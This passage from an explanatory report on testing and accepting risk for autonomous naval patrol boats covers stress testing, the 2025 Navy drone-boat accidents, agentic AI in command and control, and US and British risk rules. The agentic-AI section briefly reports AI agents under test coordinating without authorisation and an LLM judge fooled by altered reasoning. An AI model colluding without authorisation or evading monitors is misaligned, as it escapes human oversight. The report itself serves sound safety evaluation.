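Here *T* is the number of time steps. If the disturbances at different steps are independent, the sequence with the largest sum is also the most probable. The program gives partial credit for near misses because otherwise it would have nothing to learn from until it found a collision by chance.

Suppose ten camera blackouts in a row, each with a probability of 1%, cause a collision. That sequence has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, too small to worry about. Three wrong labels at 5% each and one late position fix at 10% also cause a collision, with a combined probability of 0.05³ × 0.1, or one in 80,000. The search should rank the second sequence higher, and the engineers can replay that run step by step to see what the boats did.

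Adaptive stress testing reports one route to a collision when there may be thousands, so it does not give the overall failure rate. Finding no collision is also weak evidence of safety, since the search may have covered the wrong scenarios. The team can check for this by putting a known fault into the steering rules and seeing whether the search finds it.

### Adversarial and live trials

In an adversarial trial, a red team tries to make the system fail. Navy crews in inflatables could try to herd the patrol boats into each other, or send one of them a false position. The crews may think of tricks that nobody put into the simulator. If the red team succeeds, this proves that the system can fail but gives little evidence of how often it would fail by chance. If the red team doesn't succeed, it may only have performed poorly that day.

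*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* recommends attacking the assembled system rather than its parts, but describes the practice as immature, with no common public protocol. It also recommends *fault injection*, in which testers introduce a known fault at a handover between components and record how far it spreads. For example, they could give one of the boats a position ten seconds out of date and count how many others change course. The STPA control diagram can show where to inject faults.

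Live trials come last because they put real vessels at risk. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends combining live, virtual and constructive testing. Live testing uses real people and real equipment, virtual testing puts real people at simulated controls, and constructive testing simulates both. In a mixed trial, one real patrol boat could sail in an empty bay while its software responds to nine simulated boats, so a collision with one of them would cause no damage.

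After that, the number of boats and their freedom of action should grow one at a time. If the team increases both at once and something goes wrong, it will not know which change was responsible. A plan for the patrol boats might be:

| Stage | Boats | Pairs | Freedom of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Scripted courses in a closed area |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Boats choose their own routes in the closed area |
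| 3 | 4 | 6 | Same as stage 2 |
| 4 | 10 | 45 | Same as stage 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 45 | Navy crews in small craft play the fishermen |
| 6 | 10 | 45 | Harbour approaches, a few hours at a time |

Stage 4 also involves more operators. The ODD limits each operator to four boats, so ten boats need three operators. One operator may stop a boat just as another sends a second boat past it.

Live trials are too few to demonstrate a low accident rate. After 20 ten-boat missions without a bad interaction, the team can claim with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 14% of missions would have one. The trials are more useful for counting warning signs. One sign already in the hazard log is a boat reversing its turn twice within two minutes near another patrol boat. If a given pair does this once in 500 missions, the 20 missions provide 900 opportunities to see it (20 × 45), and the team has about a five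 in six chance of seeing it at least once. This assumes that every pair meets on every mission, so the team should count actual encounters.

### The gap between simulation and reality

Every simulator leaves something out. Its waves may be too regular, its camera images may be too clean, and its radio may never drop a message. Its fishermen may hold their course when real ones would wave, shout and turn the wrong way. Running more simulated missions will not reveal a failure that depends on conditions the simulator leaves out.

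Simulators can also produce failures that would not happen at sea. Two simulated boats with identical clocks and hulls may mirror each other's turns indefinitely. In a real channel, a small difference in wind or engine response would soon let one pass. A team that changes the steering rules to fix such a failure may make the real boats perform worse.

Rare failures are the most sensitive to such errors because they depend on unusual combinations of events, for which the team has the least data. In the stress test above, the collision required three wrong labels, each with a 5% chance of occurring. If spray at sea doubles that rate to 10%, the collision becomes eight times as likely as the simulator predicts, even though the simulator might predict ordinary patrols very well.

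The best check on the simulator is to write down its predictions before each live stage, including how close the boats will pass and how often they will reverse a turn, and compare them with the recordings afterwards. Where they differ, the team should correct the simulator and rerun the earlier searches. Agreement at stage 2 supports the simulator's accuracy for two boats in a closed bay, but it is weaker support for ten boats among fishermen, so the team has to keep making predictions at every stage.

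### The US Navy's drone-boat accidents of 2025

Three failures during US Navy exercises in 2025 show what can go wrong when uncrewed boats work together. The public accounts give few details, rely partly on anonymous sources, and differ on some points.

In May, more than a dozen boats using Lattice, autonomy software made by the American company Anduril, idled automatically because they did not follow their instructions, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*, a blog post hostile to Anduril that draws on the same newspaper, adds that the Navy was trying to launch 30 boats, that they rejected their inputs, and that crews towed boats ashore until nine the next morning. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

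Anduril's defence of its record may refer to the same event. Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* that the company described a case in which crews towed several uncrewed boats to shore because of a software fault, which engineers later fixed. The company argued that large integration exercises, which bring together systems built on different assumptions, are the right place for problems to surface. That is a fair point about testing, but it would be more convincing with a published account of those assumptions.

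On 23 June, a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of a marina in California when the uncrewed boat's engine came on. The uncrewed boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. He declined medical attention. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*) that a preliminary investigation pointed to "an inadvertent command", but did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent it. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) attributes the command to a human participant without giving a source.

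A drone boat stalled during a July test off California, Reuters reported on 20 August. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, another drone boat hit its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Two rival firms, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, had built the boats. From video of the accident, The Maritime Executive identified the drifting boat as Saronic's Corsair and the other as BlackSea's Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC).

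The most specific evidence about the cause of the June and July accidents comes from one anonymous person whom Reuters describes as having direct knowledge. This person blamed a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both builders declined to comment. Two other people told Reuters that the Pentagon had since paused a contract with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels, but the pause does not establish that the company's software was at fault. The reports also do not explain why the moving boat failed to avoid the stalled one, which is the detail a tester would most want.

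None of these accounts mentions a learned component. Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026) describes operators driving the GARC manually or giving it a target to follow by radar, neither of which needs machine learning. OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025), an entry in an incident database, calls the malfunctions AI-related, but its machine-written text counts autonomous boats as AI systems by definition, so the label is not evidence about the cause. The Navy has published no full investigation, so a learned component may still have played a part.

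If the anonymous account is right, the two accidents came from interactions between components and with people, and they could have happened with entirely hand-written code. The May failure also matters for the ten-boat calculation, because more than a dozen boats idled in one exercise, which is hard to explain if the boats failed independently. The patrol boat's team should therefore add three cases to its trials: a stopped boat in another's path, an engine command sent to a boat under tow, and the whole fleet losing shared software at once.

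### AI agents in command and control

The operators ashore may one day use an AI agent to assign the ten boats to patrol areas. In July 2026, many AI agents under test coordinated with one another without authorisation. Testing a single agent cannot reveal this behaviour.

For *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, published the following month, researchers screened 26 public documents, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They then asked what each practice takes for granted about the system under test. They found eight assumptions and argue that agents weaken all of them. The examples in the table are invented:

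| Assumption | How the patrol-area agent could break it |
|---|---|
| Testers can bound the system's behaviour | It combines permitted moves so that nobody watches the ferry channel |
| Testers can specify its inputs | It consults a fishermen's web forum |
| Its connections stay fixed | Someone links it to a tide service after approval |
| Repeated trials are comparable | It produces two different plans for the same morning |
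| Evidence holds until a declared change | Its stored notes change its plans without any software update |
| Its objective stays fixed | It starts to favour short patrols because they save fuel |
| Tests of parts predict the whole | A planning agent and a fuel agent assume different numbers of boats |
| A person can supervise it | Plans arrive faster than the operator can read them |

A team could therefore complete every required test and still have little basis for conclusions about the agent in service. The researchers find the fault in the argument that connects test results to claims about the fielded system. They think the practices they reviewed do not support broad claims, such as that an agent is safe for command and control, but that narrower claims could be supported if the methods mature.

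One such claim limits the agent to a stated role and context. For example, the agent might be allowed to propose patrol areas for up to ten boats in daylight, with an operator approving each plan. This is in effect an operational design domain (ODD) for the agent. The researchers acknowledge that the idea, which comes from self-driving cars, fits military systems imperfectly because an enemy tries to create conditions that the ODD doesn't cover.

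Testers also need to recognise an unsafe sequence of steps even when the final answer looks acceptable. An agent might, for example, cancel a boat's fuel reserve while producing a sensible plan. Because such sequences are long, developers increasingly use a second language model to judge them, but this judge needs testing too. The study cites work in which altering an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%.

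A claim can also cover rules that software enforces before an action takes effect, such as never sending two boats into the narrow channel. These runtime limits don't make the agent's reasoning any more predictable.

The remaining kind of claim concerns variation between runs. Testers give the agent the same task many times, with the same settings and starting memory, and measure how much the results differ. Without that baseline, they cannot tell a real change from noise. In one analysis that the study cites, the reported effects of seven out of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the normal variation between runs.

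The study is more useful as a checklist than as a measurement. The researchers did no experiments and inferred most of the strain on the eight assumptions from the properties of agents. They worked from public documents, which may omit classified or informal practice, and chose their dozen interviewees through personal relationships. They also did not assess human supervision, although many military plans for AI rely on it. The study excludes rule-based systems and classical machine learning, so it does not discredit an ordinary test of the patrol boat's classifier.

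### An objection to the word "emergent"

Some engineers dislike the term "emergent behaviour" because it can make poor analysis sound like bad luck. The weaving boats are a good example, because anyone who had drawn two boats on a whiteboard and read the steering rules aloud would have found the problem in ten minutes.

A civilian accident supports this view. On 10 August 2024, a 45-foot pleasure boat travelling at about 20 knots ran over a small uncrewed research vessel that was holding its position on Lake Erie. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* summarises the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents. The pleasure boat complied with the equipment rules for its size. The research vessel stood one foot out of the water in three-foot waves, and a pilot ashore was controlling it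 with its navigational cameras turned off. The board found that the research vessel's operator had not adequately assessed the risk in that traffic and had not kept a proper lookout. A generous manager might instead have called the collision an emergent interaction between two vessels that were each doing what their operators intended.

Even careful engineers cannot examine every combination of behaviours in a fleet. If each of ten patrol boats can be in one of six modes, such as patrolling, giving way or returning to base, the fleet has 6¹⁰ combinations, or about 60 million, before accounting for weather or traffic. With a learned component, the engineers also have no written rules to check. Some interactions will therefore first appear in a test, however good the analysis was, and "emergent" is a reasonable name for them.

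The word "emergent" describes how the team found a problem but does not explain it. An accident report that gives "emergent behaviour" as the cause should go back to its author to state which boats, rules or people interacted and how. The hazard log should be just as specific. Once the harbour operations officer has seen two boats weave across the channel, the weaving is a known fault in the steering rules, and the navy can no longer claim to be surprised if it happens again.

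## Rating and accepting the risk

The patrol boat's team has a miss rate from the subgroup tests, but the official who decides whether the boat may sail needs to know how likely it is to kill someone. The safety manager therefore converts misses into a collision probability, rates the risk, and takes the rating to someone with the authority to accept the risk. The American procedure is more detailed than the British one and was written for hardware and conventional code. As before, all figures for the boat are invented.

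### The American risk matrix

In MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense sorts mishaps into four severity categories, with a parallel scale for environmental damage:

| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
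| Marginal | At least one lost working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | No lost working day | Under $100,000 |

A collision with a skiff could kill its crew, so its severity is rated catastrophic. The scale has no higher category, so a collision with a water taxi carrying twelve passengers gets the same rating as a collision with a boat carrying one fisherman. The hazard log should therefore state how many people are at risk.

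Probability has six levels. The mandatory definitions are in words, such as "likely to occur sometime in the life of an item" for *occasional*. The numbers below come from an optional appendix, and a project that uses numbers has to document them.

| Probability (example range) | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (0.1 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
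| Probable (0.01 to 0.1) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.001 to 0.01) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (one in a million to 0.001) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below one in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The sixth level, *eliminated*, applies only when the hazard no longer exists, and no amount of training or warning can justify assigning it. A service may formally approve its own version of the matrix. The Department of the Air Force (2026) still referred to 882E's High level in a safety supplement of 1 May.

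### The patrol boat's rating

Suppose a patrol boat encounters 1,000 craft in its service life and one miss in 50,000 ends in a collision, because helmsmen usually turn away in time. Then:

lifetime collision probability ≈ 1,000 × miss rate ÷ 50,000

The miss rate was 3.1% on the original test mix and 13.2% after correction for the share of fishing boats in the patrol area. The collision probability is about 0.0006 (*remote*) at the lower rate and about 0.0026 (*occasional*) at the higher rate. For a catastrophic mishap, the correction raises the rating from Serious to High without any change to the boat, so a more senior official must accept the risk.

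The boundary of 0.001 corresponds to a miss rate of 5%. Given the uncertainty in the fishing-boat results, the true miss rate is between about 11% and 16%, and the boat is rated High anywhere in that range. The reweighted classifier considered earlier would miss 7.8% of craft in the patrol area. It would prevent about four in ten of the expected collisions, but the rating would still be High.

The rating is Serious when the miss rate is below 5%, until it falls to 0.005%, or one craft in 20,000. A team that cut its miss rate from 4% to 0.4% would prevent nine-tenths of the collisions, but its rating in the matrix would not change. The log should therefore record the estimated probability as well as the level.

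The figure of one collision per 50,000 misses matters as much as the miss rate, and the team knows much less about it. Both miss rates would give a High rating if one miss in 20,000 led to a collision, and a Serious rating if one in 200,000 did. The correction for fishing boats changes the rating only if the true figure is between about one in 31,000 and one in 132,000.

The rating also depends on what the team counts as one exposure. The Department's appendix allows several bases, including the life of one item, flight hours and years of service. For the patrol boat, three possible choices give different results:

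| Exposure | At 3.1% missed | At 13.2% missed |
|---|---|---|
| One encounter | 0.0000006: Medium | 0.0000026: Serious |
| One boat's service life | 0.0006: Serious | 0.0026: High |
| Service lives of ten boats | 0.006: High | 0.026: High |

A manager who wanted to avoid asking a senior official to accept the risk could rate it per encounter, which gives a lower probability than rating it over a boat's service life. The service life of one boat is the best basis here because it matches the mandatory wording for an individual item. The team should choose the basis before it has any results, and show the fleet's total risk beside it, since the fishermen will meet all ten boats.

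### How much checking the software needs

The Department does not let a project rate software by severity and probability alone. It holds that the failure probability of a single software function is hard to determine and "cannot be based on historical data". Instead, as in the functional hazard analysis, the amount of checking depends on severity and on the software's degree of control. The standard divides that control into five *software control categories*, and the combination gives a *software criticality index*. For catastrophic mishaps, the scheme works like this:

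| Software control category | What it means | Index | Minimum work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Nothing can reliably intervene in time | 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | An independent safeguard has time to intervene | 1 | Same as category 1 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | A person or device must complete the command, with several independent safeguards | 2 | Same as category 1, without code analysis |
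| 4. Influential | The software informs an operator, who need not act to prevent the mishap | 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth |
| 5. No safety impact | The software has no control over anything hazardous and provides no safety information | 5 | None |

The index measures how much checking the software needs, not how risky it is. A conventional program with an index of 1 can be low-risk once the team has done that checking.

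The patrol boat's classifier has an index of 1, so the team must analyse its code. The team could review the few hundred lines that run the neural network, find no faults, and still learn nothing about how the classifier treats skiffs. If the team instead admits that code analysis cannot show this, the task is incomplete, and the Department requires the project to record the software's contribution to risk as High, whatever the collision calculation gave. The programme manager must then decide whether to pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of a High risk, though more money may not make the missing analysis possible for a learned component.

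The Department's warning about software probabilities also applies poorly to the classifier, because engineers can easily count the classifier's misses in a sample of photographs. The warning is still partly relevant, since a miss rate measured in one place and season may not hold in another.

A project can avoid code analysis by moving the software into category 3, for example by adding a person to the function, as Nagy and Miller propose. The user of their fictional delivery robot can take manual control, check the recipient by eye, cancel the delivery, or switch from learned recognition to a conventional method.

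Such controls help only if the user notices the error in time. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, explain why people supervise machines poorly: they become dependent on the automation, misread which mode it is in, tire of alarms, and lose skills through lack of practice. The patrol boat's operator watches up to four boats, has less than twenty seconds to react, and sees video with the classifier's labels on it. The boat therefore belongs in category 1 until a trial shows that operators catch skiffs the classifier misses.

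The Department has known about the poor fit for years. The cover letter to a January 2021 draft revision called the standard's guidance on AI "woefully lacking" (quoted in Green, 2023, *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*). The draft included a separate, unfinished criticality index for AI.

### Why trials cannot show one in a million

Suppose the team runs *n* independent trials and sees no failures. If the true probability of failure per trial is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

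(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

To show that a failure is rarer than one in a million, the team needs about three million trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/*n* for *n* trials, and the team needs about 4.7 million trials in total.

For the lifetime rating, each trial is a boat's whole service life. To show that a collision was even *remote*, with a probability below 0.001, the team would need 3,000 service lives, or three million encounters, without a collision. Ten boats that each met 20 craft a day would take 41 years to reach that total. To show that a collision was *improbable*, the team would need three billion encounters without one.

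The calculation for the patrol boat avoids this by splitting the probability into two parts. The team can estimate the miss rate from a few thousand encounters, since misses are common. But it cannot observe how often a miss leads to a collision. To support a figure of one in 50,000, it would need 150,000 misses without a collision, or more than 1.1 million encounters at a miss rate of 13.2%. That figure has to come from other sources, such as near-miss reports, traffic simulations or experienced harbour pilots.

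Multiplying an average miss rate by an average collision rate can also understate the danger. Low sun may blind the camera and the skiff's helmsman at the same time, so the helmsman may fail to turn in the same encounters in which the boat fails to detect the skiff. The team should estimate both rates separately for glare, dusk and rough water.

More trials do not help if they are run in the wrong conditions. Three million encounters with yachts would provide almost no evidence about fishing boats, although the formula would still give a bound of one in a million. Kroll and Berzins argue that performance in real use is necessarily lower than test estimates, because no dataset covers everything that can happen. This is too strong, because testers can deliberately fill a test with hard cases, but it is a sensible default assumption for the patrol boat. They also ask how long such an estimate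 remains valid as the world changes, which testers cannot determine from the number of trials.

### Arguments that do not depend on a tiny probability

A project can specify the work required instead of a probability, as the criticality index does. Green describes fourteen tasks, developed by Nagy for AI functions, that cover requirements, architecture, algorithm design, code and testing. The more confidence a function needs, the more of these tasks the developers carry out. The project avoids inventing a precise figure, and the supplier knows what to do. But completing the tasks does not guarantee safety. A team could do them all carefully and still have a classifier that misses three fishing boats in ten, so the project also needs to set a performance requirement.

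The Department's optional criteria for software faults are more useful because they concern the system's protection rather than the developers' effort. For a fault that could lead to a catastrophic mishap, the risk is High if no independent safeguard remains, Serious if one safeguard or human action remains, Medium if two remain, and Low if three remain. The patrol boat's risk is better rated High than Serious because the operator's stop command is not fully independent of the classifier.

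A safety case can instead set out what the team does not know. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose this approach for the Pentagon in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. The developer makes the top-level claim that the system will achieve its purpose within its defined scope without unacceptable risk, and supports it with arguments and evidence. The decision-maker considers the known residual risks and the risk that the team has misunderstood them. Acceptance also depends on continued checks in service. For the patrol boat, the team would state in the safety case that no accident data support the figure of one collision per 50,000 misses, and that the rating would be High if the figure were one in 20,000.

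There is no agreed way to decide how much doubt is too much. In 2022, Kroll and Berzins called assurance cases for AI ad hoc. The framework offers definitions and a process but leaves the choice of risk assessment method to the developer, who usually wants the system approved. A well-written case can make weak evidence sound adequate. An independent reviewer should therefore try to rebut the case, and the official should see the objections the team could not answer.

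The British rules also allow a comparison with whatever the AI replaces. In paragraph 208 of JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence says that a team "may be able to argue" that the risk is no greater than with the existing technology or human decision-maker. Paragraph 77 describes a similar test for performance targets, called "Globally At Least Equivalent". This approach is appealing because a trial can partly test the comparison. The navy could put lookouts and the classifier on the same boat and count what each misses.

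Comparing average miss rates can hide a change in who bears the risk. Suppose the lookouts on crewed patrols miss 8% of every type of craft. The reweighted classifier misses 3% of common craft and 15% of fishing boats, which averages 7.8% in the patrol area. It passes the comparison, even though it is almost twice as likely as the lookouts to miss a fishing boat. The team should require equivalence for each group that the autonomous boats endanger.

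Equal miss rates may not mean equal risk either. A lookout who overlooks a skiff at 200 metres may spot it at 50, whereas the classifier may keep labelling it as open water. If uncrewed boats are cheap enough for the navy to run three times as many patrols, collisions could triple even with the same risk per encounter. The old system may itself have been unacceptable. With one collision per 50,000 misses, the lookouts' 8% miss rate would also be rated High. Paragraph 76 requires the team to consider whether existing targets are still acceptable before relying on them.

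The Ministry also recognises that some gaps in the argument are too large. Paragraph 206 calls the risk in the assurance process "assurance risk" and forbids the use of AI where that risk is too high, but gives no threshold.

For the patrol boat, the matrix rating should determine who must approve the risk, and the safety case should explain how far that rating can be trusted. The comparison with lookouts is a useful check on both, but it should not be the main argument because nobody has yet measured how well the lookouts perform.

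### Who accepts the risk

In the American system, a risk's matrix rating determines which official can accept it. The 2015 edition of the Defense Department's acquisition instruction, 5000.02, assigned High risks to the service's top acquisition executive, Serious risks to an official at the level of a program executive officer, and Medium and Low risks to the programme manager. The 2012 text of MIL-STD-882E refers to that instruction by number, but the scope note in GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), the catalogue entry for the amended standard, refers to the whole 5000 series. The project therefore has to find the instruction currently in force.

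The reform that Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in November 2025 makes it less clear who accepts risks at the middle level. It replaced program executive officers with *portfolio acquisition executives*, who run groups of related programmes, report to the service's acquisition executive, and have more freedom to trade cost, schedule and performance against one another. They probably now accept Serious risks, but older documents still name program executive officers. The team should get the name of the accepting official in writing before the boat sails.

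The reform also makes these executives answerable for fast delivery, which gives them a reason to accept a risk rather than delay the programme to reduce it. The standard partly offsets this by requiring a *user representative* of equivalent rank to formally agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk. This person represents the command that will use the boat, or the people and equipment exposed during a trial. Nobody in the process represents the fishermen, so the navy should ask the harbour authority for its view and put the answer in the file.

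In the British system, commanders called *duty holders* accept the risk to life from activities they control. If a delivery duty holder, who is close to the activity, cannot show that a risk is both tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), they refer it to an operating duty holder and, if necessary, to a senior duty holder. In the American system, an estimate that rises from 0.0009 to 0.0011 changes which official must accept the risk. The British system leaves more to judgement, because the same rise moves the decision to another duty holder only if the current one can no longer justify the risk.

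For AI, JSP 936 also requires the receiving organisation's Responsible AI Senior Officer to understand and accept the risk of using a system when it passes from development into use (paragraph 102). Anyone who reuses an existing model must first have access to its assumptions and known errors (paragraph 166). If a second port wanted the patrol boat's classifier, the port's risk owner would need to see the result for fishing boats as well as the average. Both countries require a further decision if the risk changes after approval.

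### Fewer testers and faster fielding

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered cuts to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently checks whether major weapons work and reports to him and to Congress. He reduced its staff from 94 to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential functions, and estimated that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, warned that such a small office might not be able to oversee critical programmes properly.

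A small project such as the patrol boat might never have attracted the office's attention. The office's reduced staffing could still affect the project, because the office is responsible for Manual 5000.101 and now has fewer people available to write the manual's promised extension to reinforcement learning and generative AI.

The Department's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not behave quite as intended. It calls for new commercial models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Because MIL-STD-882E is departmental policy, the board could in principle waive it.

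There is a serious case for fielding systems quickly. Kapusta and colleagues, several of whom work in the Pentagon's AI office, argue that uncertainty about requirements and testing has kept useful systems out of service while threats change quickly. Delay also creates risks that the risk matrix leaves out. Until the patrol boat is ready, the navy must send sailors out in its place or leave the harbour unwatched. Some faults show up only in real use, so a long programme of unrealistic tests may postpone their discovery.

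The case against haste starts from the same military aim. Kroll and Berzins point out that adopting fragile AI could erode the advantage it was meant to provide. All ten boats share the classifier's faults, so one fatal collision could keep them all in port for longer than the testing would have taken. A hasty assessment could also have missed the fishing-boat result. With only the average from the developers' test mix, the boat would have sailed with a collision rating of Serious, and the official who accepted the risk would have relied on a probability less than a quarter of the corrected one.

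Unclear requirements cause much of the delay, and the Pentagon can fix them without removing independent testers. Kapusta and colleagues expect their framework to save time mainly through clear and consistent requirements. Cutting testers saves time only when there are few problems to find, and nobody knows that in advance for a new learned component.

The existing standard allows a project to start sooner on a small scale by asking an official to accept an *event risk*, which covers one configuration of the system during a particular trial. A trial with 100 encounters at the 13.2% miss rate has a collision probability of about 0.00026, which makes the collision risk Serious instead of High. The incomplete code analysis would still need a separate decision.

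A manager could misuse this by dividing the boat's whole service life into ten trials and having each accepted as a Serious risk. The log should therefore include a running total of encounters. At 13.2%, the accumulated probability passes 0.001 after 379 encounters, so the request for the fourth trial should go to the official who accepts High risks.

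## Designing controls into the system

The patrol boat's collision risk is rated High, so the team can either reduce it or look for a senior official willing to accept it. MIL-STD-882E ranks the possible controls in an *order of precedence*, and projects should start at the top. The best control removes the hazard. If the team can't do that, it changes the design to reduce the risk, then adds protective features or devices, then warnings. Procedures, training and protective equipment come last because they work only if somebody remembers them at the right moment. The controls below and all figures for the boat are invented.

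| Level | Model drift | Data bias | Emergent behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | No patrols where the fishing fleet is changing | No patrols at the fishing moorings | One boat at a time in the narrow channel |
| Reduce it by design | Lower top speed | Retraining on photographs of fishing boats | Fixed priority between boats |
| Add protection | Monitor that slows the boat when an image is unfamiliar | Thermal camera that stops the boat for any warm object ahead | Software that blocks a turn towards another patrol boat |
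| Warn | Alert to the operator about unfamiliar images | Horn and flashing light for helmsmen | Alert when a boat reverses its turn twice |
| Procedures and training | Weekly traffic tally | Lesson on the craft the classifier misses | Radio drill for operators whose boats share a channel |

Retraining belongs on the second level because it makes misses rarer but leaves the hazard in place. The one-boat rule eliminates the weaving in the channel, because weaving takes two boats. Closing the moorings to patrols is less effective than it seems, because the fishing boats leave every morning and the patrol boats will meet them elsewhere.

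A limit's place in the ranking also depends on what enforces it. A line on the chart in the operators' handbook is a procedural limit. If the steering software rejects any course that crosses that line, the limit is part of the design and still works when the operator is tired.

### Limits on speed, time and authority

A boat's stopping distance is:

*d* = *vt* + *v*² ÷ 2*a*

Here *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before the boat begins to slow and *a* its deceleration. With a delay of two seconds and a deceleration of 0.8 metres per second squared, the patrol boat needs 87 metres to stop from twenty knots and 27 metres from ten. If a skiff comes into the camera's useful range at 200 metres and the team wants 30 metres to spare, the boat must begin its stop within about eight seconds at twenty knots, or 28 seconds at ten. In the longer interval, the system may correct a wrong label or the skiff's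 helmsman may look up.

Time limits suit drift because it builds up gradually. The software could prevent the boat from starting a patrol if nobody has checked the classifier's performance in the past month, so that people cannot skip the check.

Limits on authority define what an autonomous boat may do without its operator's consent. It might be free to slow down or turn away, but need consent to approach another craft. *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy* (Barker, Groom and Hussain, 2025) recommends starting with little autonomy in a narrow operating envelope and relaxing the limits as evidence accumulates. It classifies AI using IEC TR 5469, a technical report by the International Electrotechnical Commission. Existing safety standards cover Class 1 AI, such as fixed rules. Class 2 AI, such as a camera classifier that doesn't learn at sea and is used alongside radar,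 needs additional methods. For Class 3 AI, such as a controller that keeps learning in open water, no accepted method reduces the risk enough.

Barker and colleagues advise against relying on Class 3 AI alone for any safety function. A team can lower the class by restricting where the system learns, having a simpler system check its decisions, or adding a fallback. Their collision-avoidance example is hypothetical, so it shows how to organise the evidence but not whether the boat would be safe.

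### Runtime assurance

*Runtime assurance* lets a learned component operate while a simpler, verified monitor stands ready to take over. On the patrol boat, it would work like this:

1. The classifier labels what is ahead, and the steering rules propose a course and speed.
2. Several times a second, the monitor calculates where that course would take the boat over the next few seconds.
3. A switching rule compares the result with fixed limits. If the distance to the nearest obstacle is about to fall below the stopping distance plus 30 metres, the fallback takes control.
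4. The fallback is a short program that engineers have verified line by line. It might stop the boat or turn it towards water that another sensor shows to be clear.
5. Normal control resumes only after the water ahead has been clear for thirty seconds. Without this delay, the boat could switch back and forth several times a minute.

The rule has to trigger the fallback while there is still enough distance for it to work. If the boat needs 87 metres to stop, a monitor that hands over control when the skiff is 50 metres away does so too late.

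The Department of Defense recommends runtime assurance partly because the fallback can recover a test vehicle whose autonomy goes wrong, which allows bolder trials. The department also warns that this approach adds complexity, puts a heavier load on the computer and creates more software to verify. The hardest task is defining the boundary between safe and unsafe states and checking it in real time.

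Some limits have simple boundaries. The monitor can use satellite positioning to check whether the boat has left its patrol area, regardless of what the classifier reports. But to enforce a boundary around a skiff, the monitor needs to know where the skiff is. If it relies on the classifier for that position and the classifier has missed the skiff, the monitor will approve a collision course.

Runtime assurance therefore protects better against bad steering than against bad perception. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes a design for a controller trained by reinforcement learning. Switching logic calculates which states the vehicle could reach within a short time and passes control to a safety controller if any are unsafe. A navy that replaced the patrol boat's steering rules with a learned policy would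 want something similar. The current boat instead needs a second source of information about what is in the water, or at least a warning that the first may be wrong.

### Why the classifier's own confidence is a poor warning

The cheapest warning would be the percentage that the classifier already attaches to each label. Most classifiers calculate it with a formula called *softmax*. The network gives each label a raw score *z*, and the probability of label *k* is:

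*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) ÷ [exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + exp(*z*₃) + exp(*z*₄)]

Suppose a classifier gives an image of a grey skiff raw scores of 6 for open water, 2 for small civilian craft, 1 for large vessel and 0 for buoy. The probability of open water is then 403 ÷ 415, or 97%. Now suppose the image matches all four labels badly, so that every raw score is 5 lower. The probability of open water is still 97%, because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. The four probabilities must add up to 100%, so they cannot show that none of the labels fits.

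In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that no adjustment to the formula can fully solve this. A classifier learns only the features that separate its own labels. One trained to tell cars from trucks may give a dog a high score because the dog happens to share a feature with trucks. The classifier's uncertainty is about which of its labels fits best, so a safety monitor can't reliably use it to establish whether any of them fits.

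Accurate confidence figures on familiar images do not help much in detecting unfamiliar objects. In *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) trained classifiers that were right 93% to 96% of the time on familiar objects, with confidence figures that closely matched their accuracy. When the researchers used the same figures to pick out unfamiliar objects of a similar kind, they missed more than two-thirds of them.

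### Detecting an unfamiliar image

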